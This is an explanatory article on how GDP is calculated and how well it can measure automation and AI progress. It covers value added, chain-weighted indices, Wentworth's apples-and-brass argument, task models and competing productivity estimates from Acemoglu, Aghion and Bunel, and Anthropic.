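# GDP as a measure of automation and as an indicator of AI progress

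## What GDP measures and what it is asked to show about AI

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. National statistical offices compile it, and governments, central banks and investors treat its growth as the main sign of how an economy is doing. People also use GDP to judge the progress of automation and artificial intelligence (AI). If machines are taking over people's work and doing it more cheaply, a country should end up producing more, and its GDP should rise faster. Some researchers and executives also define the arrival of transformative AI by a rate of GDP growth. How well GDP measures automation or indicates AI progress depends a lot on how statisticians calculate it.

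### Value added

GDP counts only final goods and services. Much of what firms sell goes to other firms, so adding up all sales would count the same output several times. Statistics Canada's *Production and aggregate economic activity*, a guide to the Canadian accounts, shows this with an imaginary economy of three firms. A farm imports $15 of seed and fertiliser and grows $150 of wheat. It exports $50 of the wheat and sells the other $100 to a mill. The mill makes $165 of flour and sells $130 of it to a bakery and $35 to households. The bakery uses its flour to make $200 of bread and sells all of it to households.

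| Firm | Sales | Intermediate inputs | Value added | Wages | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | $150 | $15 | $135 | $115 | $20 |
| Mill | $165 | $100 | $65 | $45 | $20 |
| Bakery | $200 | $130 | $70 | $60 | $10 |
| Total | $515 | $245 | $270 | $220 | $50 |

Sales total $515, but this counts the mill's wheat twice, once when the farm sells it and again in the price of the flour. The wheat is an intermediate input, a good or service that a firm uses up in making another one. A firm's value added is its sales minus its intermediate inputs, or the part of the price that the firm itself contributed. GDP is the sum of value added across the economy, here $270.

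There are two other ways to reach the same number. Value added has to end up as somebody's income, and the wages and profits in Statistics Canada's *Measurement of Gross Domestic Product by the value added approach* duly come to $220 plus $50. Or one can count what final buyers spend: households spend $235 on flour and bread, foreigners spend $50 on wheat, and $15 comes off for the imported seed and fertiliser. For a whole country the spending version reads:

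GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Investment here means spending on things that last, such as buildings, machines, software and research, plus changes in inventories. It does not include buying shares. Imports do not shrink the economy, though the minus sign in front of them often leads people to think so. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, gives the example of a foreign car in *Fundamental Concepts* (2019). Consumption already includes what a household spent on the car, so subtracting the import just removes production that happened abroad.

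The gap between sales and value added is large in real economies too. BEA put the 2007 gross output of all US industries at $26.2 trillion and that year's GDP at $14.5 trillion.

Companies buy a good deal of AI as an intermediate input, so an AI company's revenue from business customers does not directly show how much it adds to GDP. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a software firm that pays $25 for a three-month licence to an AI code generator and uses it to write a program that it sells for $100. The AI provider's value added is $25, the software firm's is $75, and GDP is $100. GDP would also have been $100 without the code generator, provided that the program still sold for that price. If the generator saved the software firm a lot of labour, the saving ends up in the firm's operating surplus,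 and Highfill and colleagues point out that nobody can separate it there from everything else that affects the surplus. When a business buys an AI application to keep, the purchase counts as investment. In another of their cases, a telecommunications company pays $100 for custom customer-service software, and the whole $100 enters GDP.

All these figures are in current prices. Nominal GDP values output at the prices of the period, so it rises when prices rise even if production doesn't. Real GDP uses price indices to remove price changes, so its growth reflects changes in quantity and quality. "Growth" below means real GDP growth.

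### Splitting up growth

Output can grow because people work more hours, because they have more equipment, or because they get more out of the same hours and equipment. Growth accounting is the standard way of splitting these up:

output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth + TFP growth

The two shares are the fractions of total income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. In the bread economy, wages are $220 of the $270 in total income, so the labour share is about 81 percent. The weights are income shares on the assumption that each input earns roughly what a little more of it would add to output. TFP, or total factor productivity, is the output growth that more labour and capital don't explain.

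In a hypothetical economy, capital receives 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent. In one year output grows by 2.5 percent, the capital stock by 3 percent and hours worked by 0.5 percent. Capital contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points of output growth and labour contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Together they account for 1.5 of the 2.5 points, and the remaining 1.0 is growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

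Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In this example it grows by about 2 percent, which is the 2.5 percent growth in output less the 0.5 percent growth in hours. Half of that growth comes from TFP and half from more capital per hour worked. A country that builds many data centres could therefore raise its labour productivity by adding capital, even if TFP doesn't grow.

No term in the equation isolates AI's contribution. Servers and software count as capital, and a firm that needs fewer people because of AI changes the labour term. Efficiency gains from reorganising work go into TFP, along with the effects of better management, good harvests and errors in measuring the other terms. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) gives the example of the airline Qantas, which saved fuel by using AI to plan flight routes. Using less fuel for the same flights reduces intermediate input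 and raises value added, so the accounts capture the gain in principle. But it appears only as part of TFP, and the paper stresses that a residual of this kind gives little insight into what caused it.

### Capability, use and output

A lot of confusion about AI and GDP comes from failing to distinguish between what AI can do, what people use it for, and how much more the economy produces as a result.

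AI capability is what AI systems can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses them for it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a well-known benchmark from OpenAI, tests capability in 44 occupations where most of the work is digital, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their actual work. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared the AI's product with a human expert's without being told which was which. In 2025 they judged 47.6 percent of the best model's products to be at least as good as the expert's. This result measures the quality of documents, spreadsheets and slides, not economic output, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

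Other work links capability to GDP more openly. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) weights a model's accuracy on test questions by the size of the sectors the questions relate to. By this measure, an open model called Qwen3-235B, with 59.2 percent accuracy on one benchmark, "covers" $9.3 trillion, or 31.9 percent of US GDP. The paper warns that this is an idealisation, since deployment also depends on existing tools, trust, regulation and how much of the work suits AI. The $9.3 trillion therefore reflects the kinds of question the model can answer, and provides very little information about how many dollars AI has added or will add.

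Adoption means that firms or people use AI in their work at all, while automation means that software or machines perform a task that people performed before. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) compared what models could do with what people use them for. They had a language model simulate workers doing their tasks with a chatbot, list the steps, and estimate the time saved at each one. On these estimates, current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47 percent of US occupations. Yet for 79 percent of the tasks with large predicted savings, the published data on Anthropic's Claude showed little use. Both numbers should probably be treated with caution, because the time savings are simulated and people who don't use Claude for a task may be using another system. Still, the gap is big, and Wan and colleagues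 say that potential time savings don't guarantee higher productivity or lost jobs.

Surveys of AI adoption count the firms that use AI but don't measure how much each firm uses it. Two British surveys that Coyle and Poquiz compare, from 2023 and 2024, both found about a fifth of firms using or testing AI. Such a survey counts a firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

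If a new model reviews contracts as well as a junior lawyer does, but clients forbid law firms to send documents to an outside server, the model's test scores will rise without any change in the output of legal services. Wan and colleagues found that, in practice, privacy and proprietary computer systems were the main barriers to further time savings, apart from tasks a chatbot can't do, such as physical work.

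Output can also stay flat when firms do use AI. Say the bakery in the example gets free software that does its ordering and scheduling. It cuts its wage bill from $60 to $50 and still sells the same bread for $200. This automation moves $10 from wages to profits, which rise from $10 to $20, but value added is still $70 and GDP is still $270. GDP rises when the people who left the bakery produce something elsewhere, or when the bakery uses its savings to bake more. Coyle and Poquiz think that recorded output could even fall for a while, for instance if a chatbot resolves medical complaints that used to lead to a paid appointment.

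GDP can also rise without any improvement in technology. Statistical offices leave unpaid housework out of GDP but count paid domestic staff, as Statistics Canada explains. A couple who stop cleaning their own home and hire a cleaner therefore raise GDP by the cleaner's pay, even if the home gets no cleaner. In the growth-accounting example above, a 1 percent increase in hours worked, perhaps from immigration, would add 0.6 percentage points to growth.

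### Why people use GDP anyway, and what a good indicator needs

GDP is still worth looking at, mainly because the alternatives are narrower and easier to pick to suit one's case. It covers the whole market economy, so a dollar of value added in dentistry counts as much as a dollar in software. The figures are public. Most countries use GDP as their primary measure of production, according to Statistics Canada, and a common international rulebook, the System of National Accounts, makes their figures roughly comparable. AI companies also can't choose how GDP is measured. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made this point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025. He called it "benchmark hacking" when companies announce that they have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most things people can), and said that the real benchmark was "the world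 growing at 10%". He also mentioned 7 percent, and 5 percent after inflation for the developed world. The rules behind GDP do change. In 2013, for example, BEA began to count research and development as investment, which raised measured GDP without anyone producing more. But statisticians make such changes in public and apply them to every firm.

Besides being hard to game, a good indicator of AI progress has to move when AI advances, and soon enough that someone can still act on it. It also shouldn't move much for other reasons, or nobody will know what a change in it means.

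Capability benchmarks respond quickly to AI progress, and little else moves them except the choice of test, but as the contract example shows, they can rise a long way before anything happens in the economy. GDP has roughly the opposite problem of responding late. Patwardhan and colleagues class GDP growth, along with adoption and usage, as a lagging indicator, so they test capability directly. They work for a company that sells AI, which gives them some incentive to prefer measures that rise early, but the academic economists Coyle and Poquiz agree that a transformation appears in official statistics "only with long lags".

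The other causes matter more if AI's effect on GDP is small, and forecasts of that effect differ enormously. Wan and colleagues contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 expected AI to add about 0.9 to 1.6 percent to GDP over a decade, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who thinks AI could enable growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. Spread evenly, Acemoglu's figure is 0.09 to 0.16 percentage points a year. Ordinary booms and recessions change growth by far more than that. BEA also calculates US output in two ways, from spending and from incomes, and the totals should be identical but differ because the source data do. If Acemoglu is right, nobody will be able to identify AI's effect in the headline growth rate, whereas sustained growth of 10 percent a year in a rich country would be hard to miss.

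## How real GDP combines goods whose prices move differently

A country produces bread, haircuts, lorries and hospital visits, and no physical unit can sensibly add these together. Measuring by weight would make gravel one of the most important products in the economy, and counting items would treat a paper clip and an aeroplane as equal. GDP instead adds goods and services by their value in dollars. If a loaf costs $4 and a haircut $20, one haircut counts as five loaves. This is because someone who pays $20 for a haircut could have bought five more loaves instead, so at the margin the two must be worth about the same to them.

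Adding up goods at their prices works well enough within a single year. Between years, however, relative prices change, so there are two exchange rates between loaves and haircuts and no obvious reason to prefer either. The choice can greatly change measured growth. Karl Whelan's *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (2000) calculates that US growth in 1998 was 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. Computers had become vastly cheaper since 1970, so the computers Americans bought in 1998 count for far more at 1970 prices. People tend to buy more of whatever gets cheaper, so older prices usually give higher growth, an effect economists call substitution bias.

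### Old prices, new prices and averages

A quantity index measures how much output has grown between two years. Write p₀ and q₀ for the price and quantity of a good in the earlier year, p₁ and q₁ for the later year, and Σ for adding up over all goods. The three standard indices are:

Laspeyres = Σ p₀q₁ / Σ p₀q₀

Paasche = Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₁q₀

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

The Laspeyres index values both years' output at the earlier year's prices, and the Paasche index uses the later year's. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two.

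In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an economy that produces only apples and brass. Someone invents a much better way to make brass. Its price falls to a tenth of what it was and people buy five times as much of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same.

| | Apple price | Apple quantity | Brass price | Brass quantity | Total spending |
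|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $1 | 3 | $1 | 3 | $6.00 |
| Year 1 | $1 | 3 | $0.10 | 15 | $4.50 |

Laspeyres = (3 × $1 + 15 × $1) / (3 × $1 + 3 × $1) = $18 / $6 = 3

Paasche = (3 × $1 + 15 × $0.10) / (3 × $1 + 3 × $0.10) = $4.50 / $3.30 ≈ 1.36

Fisher = √(3 × 1.364) ≈ 2.02

Depending on the index, output has tripled, grown by 36 percent, or roughly doubled. The gap is usually much smaller. In an example from BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), people buy twice as many apples and a third fewer oranges, and the three indices show growth of 20, 6 and 13 percent.

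Total spending in Wentworth's economy falls by a quarter, even though people have more brass and no fewer apples. Dividing the change in spending by a price index still gives the change in real GDP. A Fisher price index, which averages the price change at the old quantities and at the new ones, comes to about 0.37 here, and dividing the spending ratio of 0.75 by 0.37 gives 2.02 again. BEA also divides the dollars spent by a price index for most detailed components. Wentworth's claim that real GDP is not nominal GDP divided by inflation is therefore a bit too strong. But the whole economy has no single inflation rate until somebody picks a formula, and each formula for prices implies one for quantities.

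### Chain weighting

The Fisher index treats both years alike, but it is a poor way to compare years that are decades apart, because the prices of 1960 and 2020 are of little use for judging what happened in 1990. Chain weighting avoids this problem by comparing only adjacent years. BEA computes growth from 2014 to 2015 with the prices of those two years, does the same for 2015 to 2016, and multiplies the results. Growth of 2 percent followed by growth of 3 percent gives 1.02 × 1.03 = 1.0506, or 5.06 percent over the two years. The reference year of a chained series, which was 2017 in BEA's 2023 guide, only sets the scale, so changing it doesn't affect the growth rates.

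If the steps become very short, the difference between old and new prices disappears and a simple rule remains. Oulton (2022), in *The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity*, argues that this limit, the Divisia index, is the ideal that practical indices approximate:

real GDP growth = Σ (expenditure share × quantity growth)

The economist Philip Trammell gives the example of a good that accounts for 20 percent of spending. If its quantity rises by 1 percent, real consumption rises by 0.2 percent. The calculation always uses current spending shares, so a good's influence shrinks as its share of spending falls.

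To apply the rule to apples and brass, we have to assume how prices and quantities change during the year. If the price and quantity of brass each change at a steady percentage rate, spending on brass falls smoothly from $3 to $1.50, while spending on apples stays at $3. After a fraction t of the year, brass's share of spending is 1/(1 + 2ᵗ), which starts at a half and ends at a third. Its average over the year is 1 − log₂ 1.5, or about 0.415. Since the quantity of brass grows by a factor of 5 and the quantity of apples doesn't change, real GDP grows by a factor of 5^0.415 ≈ 1.95. This is close to the 2.02 from the Fisher index, which uses only prices and quantities at the start and end of the year.

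### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth used the example to explain something that puzzled him. US real GDP had grown by a factor of about 6 since 1960, yet on his desk were a laptop, a smartphone with maps of most of the world, noise-cancelling earbuds and an internet connection. He guessed that the equivalent of any one of these would have cost at least a hundred times an average annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all. At 1960 prices, then, output should have grown by a factor of hundreds. His explanation, and what he thinks follows for AI, goes roughly like this:

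1. Statisticians calculate real GDP at the prices of a recent year, and move that year forward from time to time.
2. When the price of a good collapses, all of its output, past and present, therefore counts at the new low price. Transistors have become perhaps a trillion times cheaper since 1960, so at today's prices all the transistors of 1960 were worth practically nothing.
3. Growth in real GDP over a long period thus mainly reflects the goods that technology has changed least.
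4. However large a jump AI makes, there will probably be something that it doesn't make much cheaper, and those things will dominate real GDP afterwards.
5. The curve would look smooth with or without the jump, so a smooth curve says almost nothing about whether AI progress will be sudden.

The conclusion matters because people who expect gradual AI progress often cite the steadiness of past GDP growth. Wentworth expected a fairly sudden jump, but he considered steady growth strong evidence against his view until he looked at how statisticians calculate GDP. One reader wrote that the post had become their usual reply to people who are sure that AI will raise GDP drastically before AI kills everyone. The reader pointed out that if Wentworth is right, nobody can use GDP as an early warning.

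Wentworth gives paintings by the old masters as an example of something that AI won't make cheaper. This is a slightly odd choice, because GDP counts what a country produces in a given period, and those paintings were produced centuries ago. Live concerts would be a better example.

### The objection from chaining

Most rich countries now calculate real GDP by chaining rather than by using the prices of one recent year. BEA has chained its US figures since 1996, including those in Wentworth's own graph. Wentworth notes this in a disclaimer and says he experimented with the chained method and found much the same lesson for long-term growth. A commenter called Bethel replied that chaining "merits more than just a disclaimer", because BEA introduced it to deal with some of the problems the post describes and nearly all OECD countries had adopted it. According to Oulton, the US and Canada chain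 Fisher indices, while the EU requires its members to chain Laspeyres indices every year, as Britain has done since 2003.

Under chaining, a good's past growth keeps the weight it had when it happened. Growth in computer output during the 1970s is weighted at 1970s prices, and the later collapse in computer prices doesn't change that weight. When BEA used fixed prices, it moved the base year forward about every five years, which changed the weights and revised the growth of earlier periods each time. Its handbook describes this practice as "rewriting economic history". According to Whelan's figures, had BEA kept the old method, moving from 1990 to 1995 prices would have cut recorded growth for 1998 from 6.5 to 4.5 percent.

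No office using these methods would publish the figure of 1.36 in the apples-and-brass example as growth between neighbouring years. The US formula gives 2.02. A European office would value the new output at the previous year's prices and report that GDP had tripled.

Whelan's estimates for computers are direct evidence that chained GDP reflects the growth of a fast-growing industry. Real computer output grew by 60 percent a year over 1996–98, while the rest of the US economy grew by 3.2 percent. Total growth was 3.8 percent a year, so computers added 0.6 percentage points, which implies that they made up only about 1 percent of spending. An industry of that size accounted for nearly a sixth of the economy's growth, which is hard to reconcile with Wentworth's statement that we learn "approximately-nothing" about the revolution in electronics from the GDP curve.

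Subtracting one chained-dollar series from another can overstate how much computers contributed to growth. BEA publishes these series in dollars, but the parts do not add up to the whole. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP, with 1992 as the reference year, makes the rest of the economy appear to have grown by only 2.1 percent a year. Computers then appear to have added 1.7 points, almost three times the true figure. BEA warns that chained-dollar levels overstate the importance of computers and other high-tech equipment. It recommends using nominal spending to measure a component's share of the economy, and its published tables of contributions to measure how much growth came from that component.

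### When a cheaper good keeps its weight

Chaining therefore removes Wentworth's first premise, but it doesn't fully refute his conclusion. A good's contribution to growth is its current share of nominal GDP times the growth of its quantity. If that share shrinks fast enough, the contribution will still become negligible, though this happens later and doesn't change measured growth for earlier years.

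Whether the cheaper good's share of spending shrinks depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people replace one good with another when relative prices change. If the price of brass relative to apples falls by a factor of k, people buy k^σ times as much brass relative to apples. When σ is below one, purchases rise by a smaller factor than the price falls, so brass's share of spending shrinks. When σ is one, the shares don't change, and when σ is above one, brass's share grows. In Wentworth's example, a tenfold fall in price goes with a fivefold rise in quantity, so σ is log 5 / log 10, or about 0.7.

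The table continues Wentworth's example for five rounds. In each round, the output of brass rises fivefold and the output of apples doesn't change. In the first case, the price of brass falls to a tenth of its previous level each round, as in his example. In the second, it falls only to a fifth, so people keep spending half their money on brass. Growth is the factor by which real GDP rises in each round, calculated with the continuous rule.

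| Round | Brass share at start (σ = 0.7) | Growth (σ = 0.7) | Brass share at start (σ = 1) | Growth (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.95 | 50% | 2.24 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.53 | 50% | 2.24 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.28 | 50% | 2.24 |
| 4 | 11% | 1.14 | 50% | 2.24 |
| 5 | 6% | 1.07 | 50% | 2.24 |

By the end, brass output has risen 3,125-fold in both cases. Real GDP has risen by a factor of about 56 when brass's share of spending holds steady, and by less than 5 when it shrinks. With an elasticity of 0.7, real GDP in this economy can never rise more than fivefold, however much brass it makes. This is essentially Wentworth's claim, and it holds even when real GDP is chained. The same shift in spending towards whatever improves slowest occurs in Baumol's cost disease.

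*Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (Jones 2002) describes an economy in which people always spend half their income on computers and half on oranges. Computer output grows by 10 percent a year and orange output doesn't grow at all. Chained real GDP grows by 5 percent every year. At fixed first-year prices, growth also starts at 5 percent, but it reaches about 7 percent after ten years and 9.5 percent after thirty, because computers make up a rising share of output at those prices even though people still spend half their money on oranges. All of the growth comes from computers, the good that technology has changed most.

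A critic in the comments on Wentworth's post argued that prices show what a little more of a good is worth to people, so in the short run real GDP weights each change about as it should. If shares of spending stay constant, it measures gains in welfare perfectly, no matter how far any price falls. If a good loses its weight, people don't much want more of it. The critic gave the example of wine made in 2058, which can't be bought today at any price and will be cheap in 2058, though nobody would call that a technological revolution. A trip to Mars might likewise become a billion times cheaper without doing most people much good.

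Wentworth answered that he wasn't using GDP to measure welfare. He wanted to know whether anyone looking at the GDP curve could tell if a technological revolution had occurred. But he narrowed his claim, saying it holds at least where the price of a good falls by more than its consumption rises. His argument therefore depends on demand having an elasticity below one, which has to be checked for each good.

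The evidence up to 2000 mostly suggests that computers' share of spending rose as they became cheaper. Whelan shows that information-processing equipment rose from 22 percent of US spending on business equipment in 1970 to 34 percent in 1998, even though its price collapsed. It accounted for 51 percent of the growth in real equipment investment between 1960 and 1980, and 63 percent between 1980 and 1998. According to Jones, equipment and software together rose from about 6 percent of nominal GDP in 1950 to about 10 percent in 2000. These figures cover only investment by firms, and households may well have behaved differently. The rising share also doesn't prove that the elasticity was above one, because firms could have wanted more computers for reasons other than their price.

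The elasticity can also change. Another commenter assumed a standard utility function, with somewhat different preferences in the two years, and put growth in the apples-and-brass economy at 71 percent. Wentworth objected that this function fixes the elasticity at one, while he had in mind people whose willingness to substitute changes as they get more brass. His description seems right to me for many goods, though it would be too quick to assume it fits any single one. If the elasticity can change, a good can hold its share for decades and then lose it.

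Rapid progress in one industry can raise real GDP as much as moderate progress everywhere for a while, but not indefinitely if that industry's share of spending is shrinking. One reader of the post compared Wentworth's economy, where the price of brass falls tenfold, with one in which both goods fall to $0.50 and people spend the same $4.50 on 4.5 units of each. When both prices fall, output grows by a factor of 1.5 whichever year's prices one uses. When only brass gets cheaper, output grows by a factor of 1.36 at new prices. With chaining, the brass economy grows by a factor of 1.95 in the first round and 1.53 in the second, but by less than 1.5 in the third, when brass is down to a fifth of spending.

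### Would 1960 prices be better?

After reading the comments, Wentworth added an update to the post agreeing that GDP at 1960 prices would be no better a measure of how well off people are, since price is generally a poor guide to value. He still thought it was the right kind of number for judging how strange the future will look to people today, because it shows how strange today would look to someone from 1960.

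Old prices have a serious problem even for this purpose, because people would not have bought today's quantities at those prices. A commenter pointed out that a rich businessman in 1960 might have paid the price of a hundred houses for one smartphone, but nobody could have sold a hundred smartphones at that price, let alone one to every American. Whelan makes much the same point about computers. The extra computers of 1998 would have been enormously valuable in 1992, but firms bought so many only because the price had fallen. Wentworth accepted that growth by a factor of hundreds was a drastic overestimate, but maintained that using today's price underestimates growth because it leaves out how much the first few phones are worth to the people who want them most.

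### Sudden changes

Wentworth's conclusion is about sudden progress, and chained indices do not smooth out a sudden change in a good that people already buy. Take a good with 1 percent of total spending. Its output rises a hundredfold and its price falls to a hundredth, so its share stays at 1 percent. If this happens evenly over ten years, it adds about 5 percent to real GDP in total, or less than half a percent a year, and could easily get lost among other causes of growth. If it all happens between one year and the next, the annual indices look very different:

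Laspeyres = (99 + 100) / (99 + 1) = 1.99

Paasche = (99 + 1) / (99 + 0.01) ≈ 1.01

Fisher = √(1.99 × 1.01) ≈ 1.42

The US formula, the Fisher index, would show growth of 42 percent in a single year, and the European one 99 percent. These figures would reflect the weakness of annual indices in extreme cases more than living standards, but the real GDP curve would not look smooth. Even if people bought only ten times as much of the good at the new price, so that its share of spending fell to about 0.1 percent, the Fisher index would still rise by about 4.5 percent.

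All of this requires that people were buying the good while it was expensive. The commenter maximkazhenkov imagined a pill that gives people thirty more years of good health. If the pill starts out very expensive and slowly gets cheaper, its growing sales will add a lot to GDP, because they are valued at close to the earlier high prices. If it is very cheap from the start, there is no high price to value it at, and GDP might even fall as the healthcare industry shrinks. He concluded that GDP growth "has slow takeoff built in as an assumption". A sudden AI improvement in something firms already pay for, such as software, would therefore probably show up in chained GDP, but a cheap new AI service that nobody had ever bought could add very little to it, even if the service changed a great deal.

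## How the automation of tasks adds up to economy-wide growth

Real GDP weights each good by its share of spending, but automation usually changes only part of the work of making a good. A restaurant that buys a dishwasher still needs people to cook and serve. Economists therefore estimate automation's effect on GDP by looking at the separate tasks that make up production.

### The task model

In the task model, firms produce output by carrying out many tasks, and either workers or machines do each one. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write this as two equations, shown here with a sum where they use an integral:

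Y = Z × (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ

- Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of task i.
- αᵢ is the weight of task i, since some tasks matter more than others.
- Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour that firms use on task i.
- ψₖᵢ is how much of task i one unit of capital does, and ψₗᵢ is how much one unit of labour does.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that it is below one, so doing a lot more of one task is a poor replacement for doing enough of another.
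- Z covers everything else that affects productivity, such as better quality.

If capital costs r per unit and labour costs w, a machine does one unit of task i for r/ψₖᵢ and a worker does it for w/ψₗᵢ. Firms automate the task once the machine costs no more than the worker. If a restaurant worker earns $20 an hour and washes 100 plates in that time, each plate costs 20 cents. A dishwasher that costs $30 an hour and washes 120 plates costs 25 cents a plate, so the restaurant keeps the worker. It switches if a new model washes 150 plates an hour at the same hourly cost, or if the wage rises to $25.

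Switching to dishwashers saves nothing at first in this example, because it happens just when the two costs are equal. The savings come later, as the machines improve. When dishwashers reach 300 plates an hour, a plate costs 10 cents, half the cost of washing it by hand. Jones and Tonetti show that the same is true of the whole economy as long as machines improve gradually. A machine that is already much cheaper than a worker when it arrives would save money immediately, which may better describe some AI software.

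### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten published a theorem in 1978 that gives a simple way to get from a single task to the whole economy:

productivity gain ≈ the task's share of all costs × the proportional cost saving

Suppose that processing invoices accounts for 5 percent of costs in an economy with a GDP of $1 trillion, and software makes it 25 percent cheaper. The gain in GDP is 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25 percent. Invoices used to take $50 billion of labour and capital and now take $12.5 billion less, which can produce something else of about the same value. This assumes that markets are competitive, so prices reflect costs, and that the freed labour and capital are put to other use.

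The rule is an approximation for small changes, but it works well for this change. If labour and capital can move freely between tasks, the exact gain in the task model is 1.27 percent when tasks can't replace each other at all, 1.35 percent when σ is 0.5 and 1.45 percent when σ is 1.

### Acemoglu's estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses this theorem to estimate how much AI will raise productivity over ten years. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) breaks this calculation into four premises and redoes it with its own numbers.

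| Premise | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI will pay | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect about 4.6 percent of the economy within a decade and lower costs there by about 15 percent. According to Highfill and colleagues, he calculates that this would raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent over the decade. Multiplying the rounded inputs in the table gives 0.70 percent, but both figures come to about 0.07 percentage points a year. His GDP forecast is somewhat higher because it allows for extra investment.

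The exposure figure comes from a study of jobs where language models could greatly reduce the time some tasks take. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study that looks at abilities instead of tasks and finds 60 percent exposure in the United States and 68 percent in Britain. Switching to this study makes the largest difference to the result, tripling it. The switch is also hard to defend with much confidence, because 60 percent is a share of tasks and Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the share of GDP is similar.

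Their objection to the 23 percent figure seems stronger to me. It comes from a study of computer vision, which found that at current costs AI was worth using in 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Using this figure for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper in that time. If costs fall by 22 percent a year, as computing costs had been, the share rises to about 50 percent, and if costs halve every year, it reaches 80 percent. Vision may also be a poor guide to language models.

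To estimate the savings, Acemoglu averages the results of two experiments, a 40 percent gain for analysts and a 14 percent gain for customer-service staff. He leaves out a third, in which programmers gained 56 percent, because its task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel include it, and for the customer-service staff they use the 25 percent gain reached after a few months. Using the lowest and highest plausible values for every assumption, they get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

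Other estimates mostly fall inside this range. Three OECD economists follow Acemoglu's approach but account for differences between industries, and estimate 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year, according to their paper's abstract as reproduced by the economics blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) started from 100,000 real conversations. Claude estimated that the tasks in them would take about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI cut this by about 80 percent. Anthropic extrapolated this to 1.8 percentage points of US labour productivity growth a year. *AI Economics* (2026) compares this calculation with Acemoglu's and finds that both cover nearly the same share of the wage bill, at 18 to 20 percent. Most of the difference between their results therefore comes from their assumptions about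 how much AI saves and whether using it is cost-effective. Anthropic does not test cost-effectiveness separately, on the grounds that people who use Claude for a task have already judged it cost-effective.

Anthropic later lowered its estimate from 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 1.2, to allow for tasks where Claude fails and for new bottlenecks elsewhere in a job. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that take under an hour and 45 percent of those that take over five hours, on requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface. Newer models probably fail less often. But Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of its own model, and it used Claude to estimate the time saved. Labour productivity also includes gains from extra capital, so the 1.8-point estimate isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's TFP figure.

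The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* goes through the four channels by which Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity, including the creation of new tasks. His estimate covers only two, automation and making workers better at their remaining tasks. It adds up savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out the value of work that nobody could do before. Aghion and Bunel likewise note that their estimate ignores AI's help in producing ideas, though they add that weak competition among AI suppliers could reduce the gains.

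However, leaving out new tasks doesn't necessarily make an estimate too low. Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks can't easily replace one another, adding a necessary task could reduce output, because somebody has to do it. They treat invention as finding new procedures for old tasks. Tilling the soil, for example, went from hand tools to an ox and plough to a tractor with GPS. How much Acemoglu's omission of new tasks matters depends on whether AI mainly creates new things people want or adds steps, such as checking AI output, to the production of things they already have.

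### Weak links

Acemoglu and his critics multiply a task's present share of costs by a fairly modest saving. People who expect far more from AI often imagine machines doing a task a hundred times better or at almost no cost. The first-order rule works poorly for changes that large, because the task's share of costs changes as the machines improve.

With two tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, the task model reduces to:

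Y = 1 / (a/Y₁ + (1 − a)/Y₂)

Here a is the weight of the first task, and both tasks start with an output of 1, so total output also starts at 1. If the weights are equal and Y₁ grows without limit while Y₂ stays at 1, the first term disappears and total output only doubles, to 1/0.5 = 2. If the first task's weight is 10 percent, the same unlimited growth in Y₁ raises total output to 1/0.9, a gain of about 11 percent. The table also keeps Y₂ at 1 and compares these results with the case where the first task's share of costs stays constant.

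| Output of first task | Total, 50% weight | Total if share stays 50% | Total, 10% weight | Total if share stays 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| × 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| × 100 | 1.98 | 10.00 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| No limit | 2.00 | No limit | 1.11 | No limit |

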